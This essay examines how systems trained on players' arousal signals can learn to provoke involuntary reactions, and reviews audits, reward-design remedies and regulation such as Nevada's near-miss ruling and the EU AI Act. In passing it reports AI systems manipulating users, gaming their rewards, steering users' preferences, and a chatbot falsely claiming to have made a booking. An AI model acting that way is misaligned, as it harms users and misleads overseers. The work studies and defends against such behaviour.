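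Suppose a company trains a puzzle game on players' skin conductance. The trained version plays sudden noises and runs a countdown before each puzzle, and an auditor suspects that both serve to provoke reactions. The auditor measures how strongly 4,000 players react to a few standard sounds and labels the top tenth "strong reactors". The auditor then randomly assigns the players to four versions of the game, 1,000 to each, and asks them to rate it out of 10 the next day.

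| Version | Arousal per minute | Rating, all players | Rating, strong reactors | Rating, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.40 | 6.60 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Trained | 0.60 | 6.74 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Trained, soft sounds instead of noises | 0.50 | 6.90 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Trained, no countdown | 0.50 | 6.44 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

The training looks successful on the averages, since arousal has risen by half and ratings have risen slightly. Removing either the noises or the countdown eliminates half of the gain in arousal, so the two features look equally suspicious until their effects on ratings are compared. Players like the game less without the countdown, so it was raising arousal by building suspense, and the suspicion was a false alarm. Without the noises, strong reactors rate the game 1.6 points higher. Removing the noises hardly changes other players' ratings because, as recorded in the log, the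 system was playing nearly all of them to the strong reactors.

An auditor who looked only at the average rating across all players could easily miss this. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference in average rating between two versions is 0.09 for all players and 0.28 for the 100 or so strong reactors in each group. Removing the noises raises the overall average by 0.16, which could be chance, but the improvement among strong reactors is more than five standard errors.

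The auditor has to identify the strong reactors before the trial, because the players with the highest arousal during it would be people who had heard the noises in one group and people who loved the puzzles in another. Unequal treatment alone does not prove provocation. If the strong reactors had been horror fans, the log would have shown the same targeting, but their ratings might have gone up.

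### Reading manipulation from people's choices

Most of these tests need the company's cooperation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues propose one that needs only a record of each user's choices and what followed them. The technique behind it comes from Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, who found that networks with one to four units often predict choices better than standard psychological models. Such small networks are also easier to interpret. For a choice between options A and B, the analysis takes four steps:

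1. Train a small network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. Express the network's preference at each moment as a logit, which is 0 when neither option is ahead and positive when A is:

$$L = \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

3. Take one kind of event, such as choosing A and getting nothing, and calculate how much it changes *L* from each starting point.
4. Find the fixed point, *L*\*, where the event no longer changes *L*. A stable fixed point, or attractor, is where the preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

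A simple learner's preference for an option gradually fades once the option stops giving rewards, so its fixed point after no reward is near 0. George and colleagues found a fixed point of −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. If positive values favour the unrewarded option, people who repeatedly got no reward from it would end up choosing it next 44 per cent of the time in ordinary play and 75 per cent under the adversary.

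They also studied the inhibition task, where a "no-go" signal means "don't press the key." The no-go fixed point moved from −2.81 to +1.32, and the go fixed point split into several unstable ones, so a small nudge would push the preference away from any of them. For real products, they propose finding each user's fixed point after no reward and flagging anyone who drifts outside the range seen in ordinary use.

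George and colleagues published two abstracts of this work, with the same main figures but different interpretations. In one, they say that adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of human decisions. In the other, they say that adversaries change only specific parts of it. In the choice task, the fixed points after unrewarded choices moved, but those after rewarded choices showed no significant change (p = 0.396). That result favours the narrower interpretation, although a non-significant test doesn't rule out a change. An auditor who monitored only how people respond to rewards could have missed the manipulation.

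The data for both papers probably came from the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues, who trained adversaries on the same two tasks and put their data online, though the source isn't given in either abstract. George and colleagues also present their four-unit networks as a replacement for the larger, harder-to-interpret kind used in those experiments.

If that is the source, the no-go fixed point is a poor guide to how people behaved. Assuming positive values stand for pressing, its value of +1.32 would mean pressing wrongly on 79 per cent of no-go signals, or about 28 errors per person, but people made 11.7 errors of all kinds under the adversary. The fixed point is the network's extrapolation to an endless run of no-go signals, which the task never contained.

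George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 per cent who resisted started nearly indifferent. But Dezfouli and colleagues tested different people with and without the adversary, so nobody in those data was measured both before and during an attack. The prediction may therefore rest on simulated attacks. Its slope is −0.86, so if susceptibility means how far the fixed point moved, people who started one unit lower moved 0.86 units further on average. The slope would be nearly the same if everyone ended up at the same point regardless of where they began.

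A flag for each user also takes a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal before their small networks beat simpler models. They cut this to 350 in one task with mice by first training a large network on all the animals, then training small ones to imitate it. Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task had only 100 choices per person.

Some flags would be wrong even with plenty of data. If the ordinary range covers 95 per cent of users, a harmless product with a million users would produce 50,000 flags. The auditor would have to check whether the share of users flagged was well above 5 per cent, and even then the cause could be innocent. For example, a game with rare but honest prizes might also teach people to persist after a loss. Neither abstract reports a comparison with such a game.

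The method is harder to apply to real products than to these tasks. A video app offers thousands of clips, and it is hard to say which of them went unrewarded. Bodily signals raise a more basic problem, because the method detects changes in how a person responds, and a system can provoke people without changing them. The hypothetical game that rotates three noises gets a normal startle reflex every time, so its player's fixed points might never move. A network fitted to skin conductance could estimate where the reaction to a repeated noise settles, but that would mostly measure habituation. A useful trial would test whether the method can distinguish a harmless version of a product from one built to provoke reactions.

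### Warning people during a conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested DISARM, an interface that alerts people to manipulation as it happens. After a chatbot's third reply, DISARM warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. It labels each reply that uses a manipulative tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a labeled reply highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic and describes the hidden motive it may serve.

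In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about money. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. Even with the tags in front of them, people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages, while 40.5 per cent of the messages showed no resistance.

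DISARM's chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice, so the system didn't have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Their AI classifier's agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment shows how much a warning can help when the labels are right, but not how to produce those labels. A system that learned manipulation from its reward may not choose a tactic in advance, so there may be nothing to display.

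Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether mistaken tags would turn people against good advice. It also tested the whole interface at once, and much of the effect may have come from the opening warning.

A warning can help someone reconsider a belief, but it won't stop them from blinking at a sudden noise. Players might still quit if warned that a game is using more sudden noises on them than on others. Smith and colleagues couldn't measure quitting because participants had to send at least seven messages.

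### Signs of drift and harm in users' records

*Auditing cognitive drift in AI-driven recommendation* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a Cognitive Drift Index for detecting how recommendations change people's thinking. The index combines three dimensions into a total and uses a small calibration run to set reasonable ranges. Each range corresponds to a level of action, so a company can respond in proportion. Zhu demonstrated the index on short health videos. The components are shown beside the total, which helps because a single component can change a lot while the total stays in its normal range.

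Zhu suggests eye-tracking or EEG only as a possible way to validate the index. Without such data, the index provides no evidence about involuntary reactions. Drift can also be welcome. For example, someone who takes up running after watching videos about it may have drifted.

*The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) examines the models that gambling companies use to find customers with gambling problems. These models draw on bets, deposits, time spent and other markers. The paper cites a review that found 11 commercial models, six built by gambling operators and five by outside suppliers. No shared test exists for comparing them. Companies claim accuracy of 80 to over 90 per cent, but these figures mean little without more detail, because a model that flags nobody is 90 per cent accurate if 10 per cent of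 customers have a gambling problem.

When a model flags people, it can flag more of them wrongly than correctly. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of customers with a problem and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If 1,000 of 10,000 customers had a problem, it would flag 800 correctly and 900 wrongly. If only 200 had a problem, it would flag 160 correctly and 980 wrongly.

The records also don't show whether a customer can afford a loss, and a loss that one customer can afford may ruin another. Ghaharian and colleagues add that what a model learns may not carry over to another brand or a later period. Companies can also miss obvious cases. The UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million in March 2025, partly for failing to identify an at-risk customer who had staked £23,674 in 13 days.

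These models could help in a randomised comparison, although a flag alone doesn't show that a particular game caused the harm. An auditor could run the same model on customers given the trained version of a game and customers given the untrained one, and compare the shares it flags. Ghaharian and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 per cent of people who play online casino games or slots have a gambling problem. If the trained version raised this to 20 per cent, the imaginary model above would flag 24.0 per cent of customers instead of 21.2. With 1,000 customers in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but with 10,000, which a large online casino could supply, it would be nearly five standard errors. The trained version might also raise the number of flags by making people bet more often without harming them, so the auditor would still have to ask some of those customers how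 they felt about their gambling.

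## Changing the reward and the training

An audit catches provocation only after a system has learned it. Designers can also try to prevent the learning by changing the reward, the actions available to the system or the way it trains. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on real people and the more theoretical ones only in simulations. No public experiment has compared a system that provokes involuntary reactions with the same system after a remedy.

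### Adding enjoyment and capping arousal

In the invented game, swapping a puzzle for a fresh noise adds 0.6 units of arousal and costs the player 3 units of enjoyment. Suppose the designers add enjoyment to the reward with a weight *w*:

$$\text{reward} = \text{arousal} + w \times \text{enjoyment}$$

The swap now increases the reward only if 0.6 is more than 3*w*, so any weight above 0.2 makes puzzles alone the best policy. When a noise has begun to wear off, it adds less arousal and the swap earns even less. The threshold is the same in the version of the game that rotates three noises.

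The designers could instead cap the arousal that counts in any one minute. The table shows the average reward per minute under each scheme.

| Reward | Puzzles only | Noise, puzzle, puzzle | Noise, noise, puzzle, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal alone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Arousal + 0.25 × enjoyment | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The same, if players overrate noises by 1 point | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.825 |
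| Arousal capped at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Arousal capped at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Arousal capped at 0.4, + 0.05 × enjoyment | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

Adding enjoyment to the reward works only if the system measures it well. If players rate everything a point too high, nothing changes, because the gap between puzzles and noises stays the same. If they overrate only the noises, perhaps to be polite, the gap shrinks. At a weight of 0.25, overrating the noises by more than 0.6 points makes them more rewarding than puzzles again. At a weight of 1, the error would have to exceed 2.4 points, but most of the reward would then come from ratings, which a system can exploit, as the chatbot did when it falsely claimed to have made a booking. No weight is high enough if players rate noises as highly as puzzles.

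Honest ratings can also mislead if a game uses one policy for all its players. Suppose a quarter of the players are horror fans who value a noise at +3, while the rest still value it at −1. The average value of a noise rises from −1 to 0, and the weight needed to prevent noises rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A game with a weight of 0.25 would then play noises to everyone, even though three quarters of the players dislike them.

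A cap of exactly 0.4 removes any gain from the noise but leaves a tie, so a game that already plays noises gets no extra reward for stopping. Adding enjoyment to the reward, even with a tiny weight, helps with this. A cap that is slightly too high can be worse than none. At 0.5, the second noise in a row earns as much as the first, so the best policy plays noises half the time instead of a third, and the player's enjoyment falls from 1 to 0.5. The right cap also differs between people. If someone's reactions are all a quarter weaker, puzzles earn 0.3 while a fresh noise still earns 0.4.

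Some rewards, such as the checkers reward of Chu and colleagues, level off gradually instead. This discourages repeated provocation much more than it discourages a single fright.

A stricter design, used in the spider program, lowers the reward once arousal passes a target. In the trial by Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues, the high-anxiety target was 7 out of 10, and the program typically missed it by about 2.6 points, compared with 4.7 for the program with fixed rules. Some of those misses were overshoots. When the researchers grouped participants by the kind of spider that had frightened them most, each group's worst spiders had produced an average level between 7 and 9. A system that learns by trial and error sometimes has to overshoot to find the target, even though overshooting lowers its reward.

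Researchers have also tested mixed objectives on real users, though not with bodily signals. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two randomised field experiments with job seekers. The first compared rankings based on the chance of being hired, on the person's preferences and on both together. Because of the results, the researchers gave preferences a more direct role in the next version but kept hiring as the main objective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Twitter users saw two feeds drawn from their own timelines, one ranked for engagement and the other by a value they held. They then said which feed contained more of that value. This tested whether users could see the difference, but not whether the second feed was better for them.

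### Limiting what the system can do

Limits on a machine's actions apply whatever the reward is. Designers can set the maximum volume, the maximum flashing rate, the pace of events and the minimum gap between surprises in a part of the program that learning can't alter.

In the invented game, a volume limit removes the incentive only if it brings the arousal from a fresh noise down to the puzzle's 0.4 units. A limit that halves that arousal to 0.5 still leaves "noise, puzzle, puzzle" ahead, at 0.43. A limit on timing reduces the harm but not the incentive. If the game may play only one noise every ten minutes, it will still play every noise it is allowed, but the player's enjoyment averages 1.7 instead of 1.

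Designers can easily overlook a way around a restriction. For example, a minimum time between slot-machine spins would achieve little if players could still stop the reels early.

Limits can also remove actions that would have helped. In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained a motorised wheelchair live on the heart rates of ten people without disabilities. Every two seconds, the program turned the motors on or off. Its reward was highest when the person's heart rate and speed were in a moderate range. The chair could not exceed 2.5 metres per second, and it had a cut-off switch near the armrest and a remote kill switch.

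On a smooth floor, average heart rates were in the moderate range 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in a manual wheelchair. On carpet, where the program had not trained, the figures were 73 and 43 per cent. But three people spent only 34, 45 and 53 per cent of the time in range. They tended to go too fast, and the program could not brake. The experiment shows that a system can learn from heartbeats in real time within tight limits. It provides little evidence about whether such a system would learn to provoke reactions, because moderate exertion was the actual goal and the researchers did not test the chair without its limits.

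Designers can also limit experimentation by training the system on recordings, so that nobody has to sit through its failed attempts. But the system may overrate actions it has never seen tried. Chu and colleagues' robot had nine possible responses in each of 18 situations, and their recordings covered only 63 per cent of the combinations. The recorded games were worth −1.36 on average, but all six learning methods gave higher estimates. One estimate reached 324, which is impossible because each of about 46 steps can earn at most 1. The most accurate method deliberately gives low estimates for unfamiliar actions. Otherwise, a robot might choose a response that people dislike because the recordings don't show how they react to it.

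### Using the signal only as a brake

Designers can take the bodily signal out of the reward and use it only to stop or soften the experience. Alongside its reward, the spider program had an automatic stop that ended the session if someone reached the maximum anxiety level.

Adding a rule that limits arousal may change nothing if the system is still rewarded for arousal. A rule that forces two calm minutes after every fright would not change the invented game, which already plays "noise, puzzle, puzzle". If the system is instead rewarded for time spent playing, it might learn to keep arousal just below the level that triggers the rule.

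A brake also acts too late to prevent the first startle, because people blink well before their skin conductance changes. And since the sensor can't distinguish delight from distress, the brake would soften the enjoyable moments of a race as well as the distressing ones.

An action meant to calm someone can startle them. In *When Seconds Count* (2026), researchers designing virtual-reality emergency training for inexperienced doctors asked seven trainees and five senior physicians how the system should respond to stress. One senior physician objected to a breathing guide that appeared suddenly in the middle of the view, saying, "That would startle me and block what I need to see." The group preferred a soft pulse at the edge of vision when heart rate or skin conductance changed. Some also worried that trainees would come to depend on the help and be overwhelmed without it.

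To find out whether a brake works because it follows the person's body, researchers need to compare it with one that doesn't. The virtual flying experiment in *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* included flights in silence and flights with a sham heartbeat signal, half of it artificial. *At the Speed of the Heart* (2025) compared three conditions: a virtual cyclist who responded to the rider's heart rate, one who moved at random, and no cyclist.

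### Learning what people want without steering it

A system trained on mixed rewards can still earn more by influencing the person who supplies them. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) looked for ways of learning a reward that the learner cannot steer. They imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the answer with the higher reward by asking the mother.

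They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here *R* is a possible reward, *h* is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible world. The agent's experience affects its beliefs about which world it is in, but each world already determines the reward.

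An instruction to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable, meaning the agent cannot change which reward it is told to maximise. If the instruction is to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write in the envelope itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would have contained.

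They tested this in a small simulated grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and went straight to the money. It scored itself 4.9 points, but the correct reward was −0.1. The agent with the remedy fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

An agent that can't shift its reward on average may still be able to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50 per cent, as it is for black, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

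For the puzzle game, an uninfluenceable reward could be the rating the player would have given each activity if the game had never run. A startle would count only as evidence about that rating. In practice, designers might collect ratings beforehand and freeze them, but then they couldn't correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent can almost certainly steer a process that people can modify while it runs. They also assume that the agent knows what causes what and how likely each outcome is, which nobody knows in detail for a person playing a game.

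Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method that includes this one as a special case. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

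$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

*U* is the ordinary reward, *a* is the action being considered, and *Z* with the subscript *ā* is the delicate state that would have followed the default action. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

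In the puzzle game, the delicate state would be the player's startle. If all of the noise's arousal comes through startle and all of the puzzle's through enjoyment, the noise scores 0 and the puzzle 0.4. But the sensor measures only total arousal, so the designers need a causal model to divide it between startle and enjoyment. If they wrongly attribute more than 40 per cent of the noise's arousal to enjoyment, the noise scores above 0.4 and again earns more reward than the puzzle.

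Experiments can't fully supply such a model. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot separate these paths for effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Designers also have to choose the default action and predict what would have followed it. Where they can't, Farquhar and colleagues suggest assuming a typical rate of change or holding the delicate state fixed.

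In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are harmless. Startle does not meet that condition, because a bang makes people jump even if the system has no incentive to startle them.

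### When the person's preferences change

A designer can also penalise a system for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for content that equally suited three versions of the user: as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations.

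| How well the content suited | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

All the users were simulated. The penalty reduced engagement, the score for current preferences, by about 30 per cent. The total more than doubled, but the new system was trained to raise it, so the increase shows that the training worked, not that anyone would be better off. These figures also assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers trained an ordinary recommender on their learned model and used the same model to judge it, they estimated a total of 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The learned model still ranked the penalised system higher.

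The penalty would not catch the noise in the puzzle game, because the player dislikes noises just as much at the end as at the start. It is better suited to a game that changes people's tastes. Suppose a player becomes a horror fan after ten noises and then values each one at +3. If the reward is arousal plus 0.25 times enjoyment, the game loses 1.5 units during the half hour of "noise, puzzle, puzzle" that converts the player, then makes up the loss in less than six minutes. Here, adding enjoyment to the reward gives the game an incentive to change what the player enjoys.

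Whether that is bad depends on which version of the player's preferences the designers use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases with small worked examples. In one, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them and gains 100 each time after that, so a system that looks more than two steps ahead will convert him.

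The paper compares eight objectives, and none works in general. Serving Bob's original wishes protects him here, but would also hold him to any bad wishes he started with. Another person, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that served his original wish would make him miserable. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. A therapy program held to that standard might be unable to help anyone whose present self objected.

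### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany (2025) proposes banning neuroscience and behavioural economics from AI training data. The ban would cover research on loss aversion, framing, anchoring and how rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany calls such exclusions "datarails" and argues that filtering data beforehand is easier than anticipating every way around a limit on a model's output. Companies could disclose random samples of their data, and governments could pay hackers who get a model to reveal banned material. Some medical and educational systems would be exempt.

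One objection is that a system could discover the same weaknesses by itself. Skladany accepts that models might do so from the way people communicate, but calls this a future possibility and no reason to do nothing now. Systems that learn from people's reactions have already done so. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary and the spider program both did it without psychology texts.

Exclusion might do more for a chatbot that doesn't learn from its users, since it would have to learn about manipulation from its training data. But novels, advertisements and ordinary arguments also contain plenty of examples. Exclusion would also remove research that could help a model recognise manipulation and warn people about it. Skladany cites no experiment comparing models trained with and without this material, though one would be fairly simple to run on a small model.

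## Rules on game design, sensors and manipulation

Regulators can ban a design feature, restrict the use of bodily data, or ban manipulation itself. To enforce a feature ban, a regulator only has to show that the game has the feature. To enforce a data rule, it has to show that a company collected or used the data. To enforce a ban on manipulation, it has to show what the design does to people, which is much harder. But a company can't avoid that ban just by switching to a different technique.

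### Bans on design features

Britain's Gambling Commission announced new design rules for online slot machines in February 2021, and they came into force on 31 October that year, according to CMS Law-Now's *Gambling Commission announces changes to strengthen the protections and controls* (2021). More rules followed on 17 January 2025, which the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* lists. The main ones now in force are:

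| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| At least 2.5 seconds from the start of one game to the next | Slots |
| At least 5 seconds from the start of one game to the next | Other casino games, except poker between players |
| No turbo, quick-spin or "slam stop" buttons, which bring the result sooner | All casino games |
| No celebration of a return at or below the stake | All casino games |
| No autoplay | All online gambling |

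An inspector can check most of these rules with a stopwatch and a copy of the game. The speed limit is modest, since it still allows 1,440 spins an hour. It would not have slowed the video slot machines that Harrigan and Dixon studied in Ontario, which normally took three seconds a spin. The ban on stopping the reels early would have had more effect, cutting the fastest play from 2,400 spins an hour to 1,200.

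The celebration rule targets losses disguised as wins. Guidance in the Gambling Commission's *RTS 14* still lets a game display the amount awarded, show the winning lines briefly and play a short sound. Much of the player's reaction may therefore remain. When Myles and colleagues tested a silent game, players' brains still responded to a disguised loss much as they did to a small win.

Wiggin's *Key guidance/information from the Gambling Commission* lists the Commission's initial assessment of its changes to online games. The changes removed several features on the same day, so comparing play before and after that day can't show which of them mattered.

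Nevada acted against near-misses in the late 1980s. Slot machines from Universal, a Japanese-owned company, first determined at random whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the software used a table to choose which losing combination to display, and it often put jackpot symbols on the payline. The state's gaming commission voted 4 to 1 against this practice. It ordered Universal to alter nearly a tenth of Nevada's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, though casinos could keep using the machines until they were altered.

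The reasons regulators gave were about odds, not players' arousal. Ed Allen, who ran the state's testing laboratory, argued that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the chance of a jackpot by counting the symbols that land on the payline. The rule that followed, quoted in *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007), forbids any "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player".

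The rule did not restrict virtual reel mapping, so manufacturers could still use extra blanks to put jackpot symbols just above or below the payline. Raymond Pike, a lawyer for the rival manufacturer IGT, had told a hearing in 1983 that showing extra jackpot symbols there was "false advertising", but that IGT would want to do it too if Nevada allowed it. At the later hearing, Pike acknowledged that IGT used "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, but said, "we haven't toyed with the pay line." Universal's lawyer saw no real difference between the two practices. Harrigan suggests that regulators could prevent the use of extra blanks by requiring exactly one blank next to each paying symbol on the virtual reel.

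Manufacturers thus kept near-misses by moving them one row up or down. A learning system could find a similar way around a feature ban without anyone looking for one.

### Limits on bodily data

Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2024) states that the company doesn't receive eye input from its Vision Pro headset or share it with apps or websites. Jerome (2023), in *Where You Look Is Personal*, contrasts this with Meta's Quest Pro headset, where apps could ask the wearer for permission to track their gaze. Jerome, a privacy lawyer who used to work at Meta, thinks eye data deserves stronger protection than mouse movements because people control their eyes much less than they realise.

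Apple's promise stops a game developer from rewarding a program for wider pupils. But the promise only covers who receives the data. Apple's own software could in principle adjust the display in response to the wearer's pupils, as in the research Crispin described, without the readings ever leaving the headset.

Several American states have passed laws on neural data since 2024, but their definitions don't clearly cover sweat sensors. California's law covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. The nerves that control sweating are peripheral, but the sensor measures the sweat, so lawyers could argue either way. Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Colorado's covers bodily data more broadly, but only if someone uses or intends to use it to identify people, which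 a game doesn't need to do to time its surprises by a player's sweat.

Where these laws do apply, they mostly give people some control over how companies use their data. Colorado requires consent, and California lets people limit some uses. But a player who agrees to a game that "responds to your excitement" may not know how the game will learn to use that excitement.

UNESCO's member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It also addresses bodily data from outside the nervous system that can reveal mental states, so it fits sweat and pupil sensors better than the state laws do. It isn't binding, so governments would have to write its principles into their own laws to make them enforceable.

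None of these measures would do much about a game tuned with a response model and sold without a sensor. If the volunteers whose data trained the model had consented, the company would have broken no rule, and it would hold no bodily data about the people who buy the game. Data rules could still protect the volunteers, but not the people the game would provoke.

### Bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. For a breach of Article 5(1)(a), whose text INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, a regulator has to establish four things:

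1. An AI system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" matter for systems that learn, because these systems may cause distortion that the company did not intend. The Act's explanatory text says that nobody needs to have intended the harm either. But the word "purposefully" could give a company a defence if its system found a manipulative technique by trial and error.

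*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban can apply to a subliminal technique even when people know it is being used on them, if they can't resist its effect. This would help a regulator dealing with involuntary reactions, but the regulator would first have to show that the technique was subliminal. Near-misses and sudden noises may not seem subliminal, because they are not hidden. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

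Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. An adult who startles more than most people doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups, even though a system rewarded for startling people would get the most reward from that person.

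The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It allows them elsewhere, but since August 2026 companies that use them have had to tell the people exposed to them. It also classes them as high-risk, which brings heavier duties such as risk management. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) describes an amendment that postpones those duties until December 2027.

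The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would be easier to enforce because it doesn't require significant harm. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that deciding to keep using a service would count as a commercial decision. A game could therefore break the rules by keeping someone playing, even if they bought nothing.

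The proposal is weaker on addictive features. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that "addictive design" appears in the operative text of EU legislation for the first time in this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act. But companies would mostly only have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and engagement streaks. The European Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises a digital rights group, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies continuously test on them. An off switch also helps users less when they don't know that a game is exploiting one of their reactions.

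Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that companies selling loot boxes and other paid random rewards would have to tell adults the odds and let them turn these rewards off, and could not sell them to minors. The disclosed odds would cover how often a player gets a rare item, but not how often the animation shows one rolling past. Two industry groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate".

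The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. A separate proposal would allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*. The draft act has no exception for gambling, but Tupikova (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object*, reports that the lotteries' association wants one. If they get one, the law could cover loot boxes but not slot machines.

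### A game that learns when to show near-misses

Suppose an online slot game comes with a wristband that measures skin conductance. A random draw determines which spins win. A learning system chooses which losing spins to display as near-misses, and its reward is the size of the player's skin conductance response. It learns to leave enough ordinary losses between near-misses for the reaction to recover. In a second version, the game's maker trains the system on volunteers who wear the wristband, then sells the game without it.

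| Rule | What a regulator has to show | With the wristband | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's ban on secondary decisions | Software selects which loss to display | Breach | Breach |
| State neural-data laws | The company measured the player's nervous system, as each law defines this | Unclear | No breach |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | The system infers an emotion from the player's body | Must tell players, if it does | Doesn't apply |
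| AI Act, manipulation | Manipulative technique, impaired decision, significant harm | Possible breach | Possible breach |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | The interface is likely to manipulate players or distort their spending | Probable breach | Probable breach |

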